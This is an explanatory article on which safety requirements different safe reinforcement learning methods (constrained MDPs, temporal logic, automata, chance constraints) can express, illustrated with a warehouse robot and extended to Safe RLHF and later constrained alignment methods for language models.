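# Which safety requirements can each safe reinforcement learning method express?

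## What does it mean for a method to express a safety requirement?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually learns to act in ways that score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must meet even if doing so lowers its score. For example, a delivery robot should not run people over, even if that would save time.

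Each family of safe reinforcement learning methods expresses safety requirements in its own form. A constrained Markov decision process sets a limit on expected cost, a barrier function describes a set of states that the system must not leave, and a shield enforces a formal rule about sequences of events. A requirement that takes one line to write in one form can be impossible to write in another. To compare the families, we need a common definition of what it means to express a requirement correctly, and a fixed list of requirements to try on all of them. We take the list from the example of a warehouse robot that shares its floor with people.

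### States, actions, policies and trajectories

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a distribution over starting states. For the robot, a state might record its position, speed and battery charge, and where the nearest people are. An action might be a command to the wheels. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The model also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, such as one point for each parcel delivered.

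A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns a probability to each action in each state. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also defines policies that choose actions based on the whole history, and one of the robot's requirements will need some memory of this kind. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions. Running the same policy again may produce a different trajectory, because people walk about and wheels slip. A policy therefore gives a probability distribution over trajectories, and an expected value is an average over that distribution.

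A cost function gives each state and action a number for how unsafe it is. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each second in the aisle where people walk and 0 elsewhere, the total over a shift is the number of seconds it spent there. Subtracting this cost from the reward would give a single number to maximise, but somebody would have to decide how many parcels a second in the aisle is worth, and with enough parcels waiting, the robot would spend all day there. Such trade-offs are hard to set, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark about how difficult it is to price a scuffed wall.

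### A specification is a set of policies

People first state safety requirements in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should visit the kitchen and the office, where the customer means the kitchen first. An expert might formalise this as "at some point the robot is in the kitchen, and at that point or later it is in the office". A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formalisation, even though it visited the office first. Menghi and colleagues collected 441 mission requirements, nearly all from development environments that practitioners use, and found most of them ambiguous.

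Hence two separate words. A requirement is the informal demand, and a safety specification is a precise statement of which policies count as safe. As far as its meaning goes, a specification simply is the set of policies it admits. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that set as

Π̂ = { π ∈ Π : f(π) ≤ 0 }

where Π contains all the policies under consideration and f turns each policy π into a number that is zero or less when the policy is safe. For a rule like "on average at most 2 minutes in the aisle", f(π) is the expected number of minutes minus 2. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward inside Π̂.

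Once a requirement's meaning is settled, a method exactly expresses it if some input to the method admits the same set of policies as the requirement. Often the best available input only comes close. It may admit only safe policies but exclude some that are safe and useful, or it may admit unsafe policies.

Even in very small problems, a method cannot always express a requirement exactly. Suppose the robot passes two crossings on each round, can turn left or right at either, and should turn the same way at both so that people can predict it. No reward function makes the safe policies precisely the optimal ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows this with nearly the same example, "always go in the same direction". Each state has a set of best actions, and every policy that chooses only from these sets is optimal. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, then both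 turns are among the best actions at both crossings, so left-right is also optimal, even though it breaks the requirement.

Limits on expected cost come closer to expressing the requirement that the robot turn the same way at both crossings. Suppose one cost function assigns 1 to a left turn at the first crossing and 1 to a right turn at the second, and the expected cost per round may be at most 1. This rules out left-right. A second cost function with the directions swapped, under the same limit, rules out right-left. Among deterministic policies, the two limits together allow only left-left and right-right. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows more generally that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. But a robot that tosses a fair coin at each crossing has an expected cost of 1 under both functions, so it meets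 both limits even though it turns two different ways on half its rounds. Whether the limits express the requirement exactly therefore depends on which policies are in Π.

It also matters whether the input has to express the requirement in one environment or in every environment. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as another only if, in every environment, it can express everything the other can. The paper compares rankings of policies, whereas the definition above compares sets of admitted policies, but the same distinction applies. An engineer who knows every transition probability in a warehouse can sometimes tune a cost function until it admits the right policies. If someone then moves a shelf, the probabilities change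 and the same cost function can admit different policies, even though the requirement, such as "never touch a wall", is still the same.

### What counts as bad, and how much of it to tolerate

Every safety specification combines two choices, and it helps to make them separately.

A safety requirement has two parts, a trajectory condition and a tolerance. The trajectory condition defines what counts as bad within a single trajectory, such as a forbidden state, too large a total over an episode (one run of fixed length, here a shift), a forbidden order of events, or a duty that the robot never fulfils. The tolerance defines how much of the bad thing is acceptable across all the trajectories a policy may produce. A specification can limit its average, its probability, or its average over the worst few per cent of episodes, or it can allow none.

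Some pairs of formulations among the seven in the survey by Wachi and colleagues share a trajectory condition and differ only in tolerance. For instance, one formulation limits the total cost of an episode on average, and another limits the same total with probability 1. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts tolerances into three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a set probability, and constraints that the method only encourages. A limit on an expected total falls in the third and weakest level.

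The robot has six requirements, which between them cover most of the combinations.

| Name | Requirement | Trajectory condition: what is bad | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ban | Never hit a person or wall | Any collision | None |
| Average limit | On average at most 2 minutes a shift in the people's aisle | Time in the aisle, by the minute | Average of 2 minutes |
| Shift budget | In no shift more than 5 minutes there | A shift total above 5 minutes | None |
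| Probability limit | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance per shift of falling off the dock | A fall during the shift | Probability of 0.001 |
| Order rule | After handling chemicals, stay out of the food area until washed | Entering the food area unwashed after chemicals | None |
| Recurring duty | Keep returning to the charger for ever | A last visit to the charger, or no visit at all | None |

The average limit and the shift budget both restrict time in the same aisle, but neither implies the other. A policy that stays out of the aisle in nine shifts out of ten and spends 20 minutes there in the tenth averages 2 minutes per shift, so it meets the average limit but far exceeds the shift budget in the tenth shift. A policy that spends 4 minutes there in every shift meets the shift budget but exceeds the average limit.

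It also matters that the probability limit is per shift, because the probabilistic level in Brunke and colleagues' scheme applies to each time step separately. If the robot acts once a second, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps, and an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step makes a fall during the shift almost certain.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

For rules about single trajectories, what a method can do about a violation depends heavily on when the violation becomes definite. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions, which were written for concurrent computer programs but fit a robot just as well. The paper treats every trajectory as endless (for the robot, one shift after another) and a property P as the set of endless trajectories that keep the rule.

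A set of trajectories P is a safety property if every trajectory outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a trajectory in P. Formally, if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ.

P is a liveness property if every finite history α has a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

The collision ban, the order rule and the shift budget are safety properties, because the robot breaks each one at a definite moment and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The recurring duty is a liveness property. A robot that has ignored its charger for a year has not broken the duty, because it could still go back tomorrow and keep going back. The definition counts every conceivable continuation, including ones that a robot with a flat battery could not carry out. The duty becomes a safety property if it has a deadline,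 such as a visit every four hours, because the robot would miss the deadline at a definite moment.

The average limit is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, because that distinction applies only to conditions on individual trajectories. No single shift violates the average limit, however long the robot stays in the aisle, so the limit does not define a set of good trajectories. "Safety property" is also much narrower than "safety requirement". The recurring duty is a liveness property, but it may still be a safety requirement in the everyday sense, for example if a stranded robot blocks a fire exit.

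The distinction also affects what a tolerance of "none at all" means. It could mean that no possible trajectory breaks the rule, or that the probability of a violation is 0. For a safety property in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the two meanings are equivalent, because a violation takes only finitely many steps and any finite history that can happen has positive probability. The two meanings differ for the recurring duty. If docking at the charger fails at random half the time, an endless run of failures is possible but has probability 0.

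### Writing rules over time

Rules about order and repetition are commonly written in a language called linear temporal logic (LTL). Robots are one current use. For example, *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator that turns a user's plain-language instructions into LTL on hardware as small as a Raspberry Pi.

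LTL formulas refer to simple facts about states rather than to the raw states themselves. Examples are *hit* (the robot is touching a person or wall), *chem* (it is handling chemicals), *wash* (it is washing), *food* (it is in the food area) and *charger*. A labelling function lists which facts hold in each state, and a formula is true or false of an endless sequence of these lists. LTL has the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), as well as operators for time. Some papers write the first three operators in the table below as letters.

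| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always | □p, or G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| Eventually | ◇p, or F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| Next | ○p, or X p | p holds at the next step |
| Until | p U q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it |
| Weak until | p W q | Either p U q, or p holds for ever and q need never come |

The trajectory condition of the collision ban is □¬hit. The recurring duty is □◇charger: at every step there is still a visit to come, which means infinitely many visits. Counting is clumsier. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a web page of ready-made formulas, gives the rule that something may start at most twice as

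¬P W (P W (¬P W (P W □¬P)))

and each further occurrence adds more nesting. The shift budget allows 300 seconds in the aisle. At one step per second a formula in this style needs hundreds of layers, where a cost function with a running total needs one number.

The order rule fits one of the page's templates exactly, the one for "P is absent after Q until R":

□((chem ∧ ¬wash) → (¬food W wash))

Whenever the robot handles chemicals without washing in the same step, it must stay out of the food area from that step on until it washes. If it never washes, it must stay out forever. The ban includes the step in which the robot handles the chemicals, so opening a drum of chemicals inside the food area breaks the rule at once.

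Replacing weak until with ordinary until would change the requirement, because p U q requires q to happen eventually. A robot that handles chemicals, never washes, and never enters the food area afterwards doesn't endanger the food, but it violates the U version. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. It is the intersection of a safety property (no food area before washing) and a liveness property (washing eventually happens), and weak until keeps only the safety property. They also prove that every property is such an intersection.

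This mistake is easy to make because the English word "until" doesn't specify whether the awaited event must happen. Schön and colleagues use ordinary until to formalise a sentence with almost the same structure, in which a robot that has been at street 5 must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. That is reasonable for a travel instruction, since the user presumably wants the robot to get to house 4. For a hygiene rule, it adds an unrequested duty to wash, and no finite record of the robot's movements could prove that the robot had broken that duty.

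### A small automaton for the order rule

An automaton is a finite machine that reads events one at a time and stores only the information needed to determine whether a trajectory has followed a rule. Three states are enough for the order rule. To keep the table short, we assume the robot does at most one of the three relevant things per step. Any other event does not change the automaton's state.

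| Current state | Handles chemicals | Is in the food area | Washes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Violated | Clean |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Given the sequence chemicals, wash, food, chemicals, food, the machine moves to contaminated, returns to clean, stays clean, moves to contaminated again and ends in violated. It can never leave the violated state. This represents the fact that a safety property, once violated, is beyond repair.

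The automaton also shows what the robot has to remember. A robot at the door of the food area that observes only its own position cannot know whether it may enter, because the answer depends on the past. If the policy also observes the automaton's state, "at the door, clean" and "at the door, contaminated" become different states, and the policy can treat them differently without any further memory. This is called state augmentation, and it also works for the shift budget, with the minutes left as the extra piece of state.

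The machine for the recurring duty has two states, "at the charger" and "away". It has no violated state because no finite history can break the rule. It accepts an endless trajectory if the trajectory visits "at the charger" infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of acceptance condition is called a Büchi automaton.

### Stating a requirement, enforcing it, and enforcing it during training

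A method may be able to state a safety requirement without being able to enforce it. For example, the formula □¬hit means that a hit must never occur. Although this requirement is precise, what is known about the environment may not be enough for the method to enforce it.

Brunke and colleagues point out that the robot's dynamics, the task objective and the constraints may all be partly unknown at the start, and that any guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. To rule out collisions, an engineer needs some bound on how far the robot slides after braking and on how fast people walk into its path. Experience alone is a poor substitute for such assumptions. For the probability limit, somebody who knows nothing about the dock and only counts falls would need about 3,000 independent shifts without a fall to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1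 in 1,000.

Methods also differ in when the requirement holds. Training produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, each a revision of the one before. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates methods that guarantee safety only for the policy they converge to from methods that keep every policy in the sequence inside the admitted set. The first group uses penalties to steer learning and can explore freely, but this leads to unsafe behaviour during training.

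The survey describes two ways to maintain safety throughout learning. Some methods fix a set of safe policies in advance, often with a barrier function, and project the policy back into the set whenever an update takes it outside. This requires a lot of prior knowledge about the environment. Other methods start from a single policy known to be safe and expand the set only as data confirm that the larger set is also safe. This requires less prior knowledge but makes exploration even more cautious.

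The safety requirement for the warehouse depends on where the robot learns. Collisions in a simulator hurt nobody, so safety after training may be enough, provided the simulator closely matches the building. If the robot learns on the warehouse floor, the collision ban must hold from π₁ onwards, and the knowledge needed to enforce it must be available before the robot collects any data of its own.

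## What can a limit on expected cost say?

Most research on safe reinforcement learning states its requirements as limits on averages, as Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. To set such a limit, the engineer needs a cost that the robot can record while it works and a number that the average cost must not exceed, but does not need to model in advance how people walk or wheels slip. However, a limit on the average does not restrict the cost of any single shift.

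### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₘ, each with its own limit b₁, …, bₘ. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_cᵢ(π) is its expected total for cost i. The admitted policies are those that meet all m limits at once. To state the average limit, the engineer assigns a cost of 1/60 to each second in the people's aisle, so that a shift's total comes out in minutes, and sets b = 2.

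Many papers discount the costs. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), for example, multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task never ends, but it changes the requirement. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a minute in the aisle an hour into the shift counts for almost nothing. A robot could stay out of the aisle for the first hour, spend the rest of the day in it, and still satisfy the discounted limit. For a shift of fixed length, the undiscounted sum avoids this problem.

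### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian method solves a CMDP by turning the limit into a price. With one cost function, it uses the expression

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − b), where λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is called the multiplier. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, and the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L = J_r(π). A learner that maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

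The method then reverses the order and fixes λ first. For a fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Two updates alternate:

1. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost and set λ to max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − b)), where η is a step size.

The price rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

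Suppose the robot chooses between two routes at the start of each shift. The route through the aisle delivers 50 parcels and takes 10 minutes of aisle time, and the detour delivers 30 parcels and takes none. At λ = 0 the learner chooses the aisle route, which exceeds the limit by 8 minutes. With η = 0.1, each update adds 0.8 to λ, so after three updates λ is 2.4 parcels per minute. After the penalty, the aisle route scores 50 − 24 = 26 parcels, less than the detour's 30, so the learner switches to the detour. The detour is 2 minutes below the limit, so λ falls by 0.2 per update until it drops below 2 and the learner switches back to the aisle route.

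From then on, the learner picks the aisle route in one update out of five. Aisle time averages exactly 2 minutes over the updates, but neither policy in the cycle has that average on its own. The policy that solves the problem picks the aisle route at random in one shift out of five and delivers 34 parcels on average. Practical implementations change the policy in small steps, which dampens these swings but doesn't always remove them. Castellano and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically guarantee the limit only asymptotically and may violate it any number of times during training.

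### Different solvers, same specification

Algorithms differ in how they search for a solution. At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks near the current policy for one that improves the reward and, according to a local approximation, still meets the cost limit. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO) instead multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the difference. It adjusts the weight more slowly than the policy.

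PID-Lagrangian methods address the swings in the route example. The standard update for λ adds up past violations, so it keeps raising λ until the policy has already changed, and then overshoots. A PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering, also reacts to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

Replacing one of these solvers with another may make training faster or steadier, but all three take cost functions and limits on their expected totals as input. A better solver therefore won't help with a requirement that can't be expressed in that form.

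### Expected cost depends only on visit counts

The total cost of a shift is the sum, over all pairs of a state and an action, of the number of times the pair occurred multiplied by its cost. Taking the average over shifts gives

J_c(π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs and ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s during a shift. The expected cost is linear in these visit counts, and so is the expected reward. This linearity is also why the Lagrangian method can reverse the order of the two choices without losing anything, provided that some policy meets the limits with room to spare.

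A limit on expected cost can therefore express any requirement that is a linear inequality in the visit counts. This includes limits on expected time in a region, expected energy use and the expected number of near misses, in any combination. It also includes comparisons. For example, a cost of 1 per minute in the aisle and −0.5 per minute in the storage area, with a limit of 0, requires the robot to spend on average at most half as long in the aisle as in the storage area.

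If two policies have the same visit counts, every cost function gives them the same expected cost, so no set of limits can admit one and exclude the other. Suppose one robot spends 2 minutes in the aisle every shift, while the robot from the earlier example spends 20 minutes there every tenth shift and none in the others. If they use the same parts of the aisle in the same proportions, and their visit counts elsewhere also agree, a CMDP cannot distinguish them. Yet the variance of aisle time and the aisle time in the worst shift differ greatly between them, so a limit on expected cost cannot express a bound on either quantity. Adding the minutes used so far to the state makes the two robots distinguishable, because their visit counts then differ.

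If the requirement is the average limit, a CMDP correctly allows both policies, because both meet it. Failing to distinguish them is a problem only if the engineer specifies the average limit when the warehouse needs the shift budget.

A limit of 0 on expected cost controls individual events if the cost is never negative, because meeting the limit then means that the probability of any positive cost is 0. So "expected number of collisions at most 0" expresses the collision ban. But the Lagrangian method handles this limit badly. λ never falls, because no policy can have an expected cost below 0, and finitely many shifts without a collision can't show that the expected number is exactly 0.

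### An example with one decision

Castellano and colleagues use a problem with two actions to illustrate the difference between an average and a guarantee. Going left earns 1 unit of reward, does 1 unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping expected damage at or below c.

In a CMDP, the learner can search only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone, because every history-dependent policy has a stationary counterpart with the same expected totals. In this example, a stationary policy is a probability p of going left. The expected number of left moves is p/(1 − p), which equals c when p = c/(1 + c).

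For c = 5, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. It does more than 5 units of damage whenever its first six moves are all left, which happens in (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, of episodes. One episode in six has no damage at all, while about one in 38 has 20 units or more. Castellano and colleagues show the same wide spread in simulations, where they compare this policy with one that goes left five times and then right, which always does exactly 5 units of damage.

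The best stationary policy, given by the formula c/(1 + c), and the policy that counts to five both go left five times and right once on average. They therefore have the same visit counts, earn the same expected reward, and do equally well under the expected-damage limit. The counting policy is far more predictable, but a CMDP gives the learner no reason to prefer it.

The right value of p also depends on the environment. In a second version of the problem, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. The best stationary policy for c = 5 then goes left with probability 5/5.6, or about 89%. The limit hasn't changed, but each move left is less risky, so the agent can make more of them before reaching it.

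### Why a fixed penalty is weaker

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward can't replace the constraint in the left-right problem, even if we try to guess the penalty that the Lagrangian method ends up with. No penalty makes a policy with an expected damage of 5 better than the alternatives. With a penalty of w per unit of damage, each left move adds 1 − w to the total, so the agent should go left forever if w is below 1 and never if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, all policies tie, including those that do enormous damage.

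The same thing happens in the warehouse. The robot uses the aisle every shift if the penalty is below 2 parcels per minute, and never uses it if the penalty is above 2. The best policy under the average limit uses the aisle in one shift out of five, and under any penalty it can at most tie for best.

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards always has a best policy that does not randomise. A limit on expected cost can make randomising necessary, because the best policy within the limit may be a mixture of a productive policy that exceeds it and a cautious policy that stays below it. A penalty on cost can make the mixture score the same as the two policies it combines, but only the limit determines the proportions.

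### Safe RLHF: a learned cost for language models

The best-known use of the CMDP outside robotics is training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In CMDP terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and an episode lasts one step.

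A single preference score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A detailed answer to a request for help with a crime is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and to label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C should give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

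The first objective in the paper is strict. It maximises the expected reward subject to

C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model may produce.

Dai and colleagues then say that guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning. They replace the condition with one on the average:

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

where d is an adjustable margin. They describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but the connection is loose. The number of harmful responses that a given d allows depends on how far below zero the harmless ones score.

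Negative costs make this limit weaker than the robot's limit on average aisle time. A shift with no aisle time can offset only 2 minutes of excess in another shift, whereas a very mild response can have a large negative cost that offsets the cost of a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives two responses with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is harmful.

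Safe RLHF still reduced the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful, from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds of training. The rounds also added new data and, from the second round, prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjusted multiplier. RLHF normally includes a term that penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model. With that term, each fixed penalty has a single best policy, which already randomises, and in principle the right penalty would give the same policy as the constraint. The argument from the left-right problem therefore doesn't explain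 why the fixed weights did worse. Adjusting the multiplier helps because it provides a way to find the right penalty and to keep updating it as the model changes.

Peng and colleagues measured how much compensation occurs in practice. They applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B and obtained an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit of 0. Yet the same cost model scored 23% of the responses as harmful. On other prompts, GPT-4 rated only 46% of responses as safe.

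Their remedy replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so that harmless responses cannot offset harmful ones. The new cost is never negative, and its average can be 0 only if harmful responses have probability 0. This recovers the strict condition that Dai and colleagues had given up, in the same way as writing the collision ban with a limit of 0. As with that ban, the multiplier can only rise, so Peng and colleagues cap it in practice. On Llama3.2-3B, their method raised the share of responses with acceptable cost from 77% to 91%, which means that 9% still violated the strict condition.

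### What later methods changed

Much of the work since then keeps the limit on average cost and improves other parts of the method. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before release. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then use held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

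This controls the risk that a model passes by luck when its true average cost is above the limit. The method still tests an average, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as replacing the expectation constraint. Being 95% confident that the average is acceptable does not mean that 95% of responses are harmless, because a model could give many harmful responses and still pass with high confidence if its other responses were mild enough to keep the average low.

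Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the learned cost. When annotators rank two harmless responses, the cost model learns to give one of them a higher cost, and enough such comparisons can push a harmless response's cost above zero. A prompt with k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels. They also found that the cost model of Safe RLHF reacts to keywords. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a response that told a novelist picking a lock without a lockpick isn't realistic and suggested calling a locksmith.

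Their replacement is a classifier trained only on labels of "harmful" or "harmless". The evidence on this choice conflicts, because Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the source of costs and found it much less effective at reducing harm than their combined cost model. The two groups used different data and training methods, so it is unclear whether the classifier or its training data explains the different results.

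Pandit and colleagues also drop the adjustable multiplier. They note that the Lagrangian guarantee holds only for an average over the policies produced in training, as in the route example, and that the parameters of a large language model cannot be averaged. They instead apply a fixed weight only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. This avoids the weakness of ordinary fixed penalties, which apply to every unit of cost. In the left-right problem, with a limit of 5 and any weight above 1, the best policies have an expected damage of exactly 5. The paper states that its objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)", although its title uses the word "certifiable".

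Other work changes the training procedure. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost, on the grounds that the strict version, which requires the cost of every possible response to stay below 0, is hard to solve with neural networks. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a long sequence of steps with discounted costs, and proves that its algorithms converge without fitting a reward model. As in the warehouse, the discount makes harm late in a long conversation count for less. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward and cost while the model generates its response.

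*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the limits to training. Some RLHF algorithms collect feedback by running slightly altered copies of the current policy. The paper requires both these copies and the main sequence of policies to satisfy every harmlessness limit, and guarantees this with high probability.

Two recent methods change the specification. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict condition on every response. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Where annotators preferred a harmful response to a harmless one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the harmless response is always the preferred one (*BSO*, 2026). Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safe responses, but also a more conservative model. They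 prove that the new objective is equivalent to the strict condition, but only for the ideal solution, which a trained network only approximates.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. They aim for a trained model whose cost is no higher than a reference model's at every quantile, including the median and the worst 1%. This requirement, called first-order stochastic dominance, would prevent mild responses from offsetting harmful ones. It is relative, though, so an unsafe reference model sets a low standard.

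The constraint used in training is weaker than the goal. It adds up the improvements over the reference model at all quantiles and requires the sum to reach a threshold, but it subtracts nothing where the trained model is worse. So a model could satisfy it by making its mild responses much milder while its most harmful responses became more harmful. The paper also gives a version that puts more weight on the high-cost quantiles, which makes this less likely.

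## How can limits on probability, bad tails and totals be stated?

The chance of a fall, the cost of the worst shifts and the cost of each shift all depend on how cost is distributed across shifts. A limit on expected cost can account for this distribution much better if the state includes a little history, such as whether the robot has already failed or how many minutes it has used.

### Chance constraints and the union bound

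The probability limit allows the robot a 1 in 1,000 chance per shift of falling off the dock. Write U for the set of unsafe states, here those in which the robot has gone over the edge, and number the steps of a shift from 0 to T. The requirement is then

P(s_t ∈ U for at least one t) ≤ δ, with δ = 0.001.

This is a joint chance constraint. "Joint" means that the probability covers the shift as a whole and not each step separately.

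A CMDP solver cannot take this formula as it stands, because the probability of ever failing is not a sum of costs over steps. The usual workaround counts unsafe steps instead. Let N be the number of steps that the robot spends in U during a shift. If the robot ever enters U, N is at least 1, and otherwise N is 0. So a variable that is 1 for shifts with a failure and 0 for the rest never exceeds N, and taking averages on both sides gives

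P(ever unsafe) ≤ E[N] = P(s₀ ∈ U) + P(s₁ ∈ U) + … + P(s_T ∈ U).

This inequality is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. An engineer can assign a cost of 1 to every step in U and limit the expected total to δ. Every policy that meets this limit also meets the chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues call this replacement a conservative approximation because it allows only safe policies but may reject some of them.

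A limit of 0.001 on the expected number of unsafe steps per shift can reject many robots that fall rarely enough to meet the requirement. Suppose a robot falls in one shift out of 1,000 and then lies below the dock for 100 seconds until somebody lifts it back. The requirement allows this robot, but at one step per second its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which is 100 times the limit. To pass, it would have to fall in only one shift out of 100,000. The expected count can also rank robots in the wrong order. If a second robot falls in one shift out of 100, but somebody lifts it back after one second, its expected count is 0.01. That is a tenth of the first robot's count, although the second robot falls ten times as often.

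Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) state the same bound as a time average in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. The expected share of steps spent in unsafe states may be at most δ/(T + 1), which is about 1 in 29 million for a shift of 28,800 steps. They prove that every policy within this limit meets the chance constraint, and that such a policy exists if some policy has a probability of at most δ/(T + 1) of failing during a whole shift. This condition is this strict because the robot might fall at the first step and stay down for the whole shift. The limit is strict, but it makes the problem an ordinary CMDP, which they solve with the Lagrangian method.

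Discounting makes the bound much worse. An unsafe step at time t counts as only γᵗ, so the limit on the discounted count must shrink to γᵀδ to protect every step up to time T. With γ = 0.99, protecting the first 1,000 seconds requires a limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Protecting the whole shift requires about 10⁻¹²⁹, which no learner could distinguish from 0.

### Remembering that the robot has already failed

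The union bound is loose because it charges for every unsafe step, when the requirement concerns only the first. To fix this, add a bit f to the state. It starts at 0 and changes to 1 after the first step in U, and it never changes back. The cost is 1 if the robot is in U while f is still 0, and 0 in every other case. A shift then costs exactly 1 if the robot ever fails and exactly 0 if it doesn't, so

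expected total cost = P(ever unsafe).

The robot that lies below the dock for 100 seconds now incurs a cost of 1 instead of 100, so a limit of 0.001 on the expected total cost expresses the requirement exactly. This works only without discounting, because discounting would make a fall late in the shift add almost nothing to the total.

*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) reverses the values of this bit. It starts at 1 in a safe state, and each step multiplies it by 1 if the new state is safe and by 0 if it isn't, so once it reaches 0 it stays there. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows that including the bit in the state makes it possible to use dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem backwards from the last step. Dynamic programming normally fails here because the constraint applies to all the steps jointly.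 An optimal policy can be a mixture of two deterministic ones. For example, if a shortcut along the dock edge leads to a fall in 0.4% of shifts and a detour never does, the robot can meet the limit of 0.001 exactly by taking the shortcut in one shift out of four.

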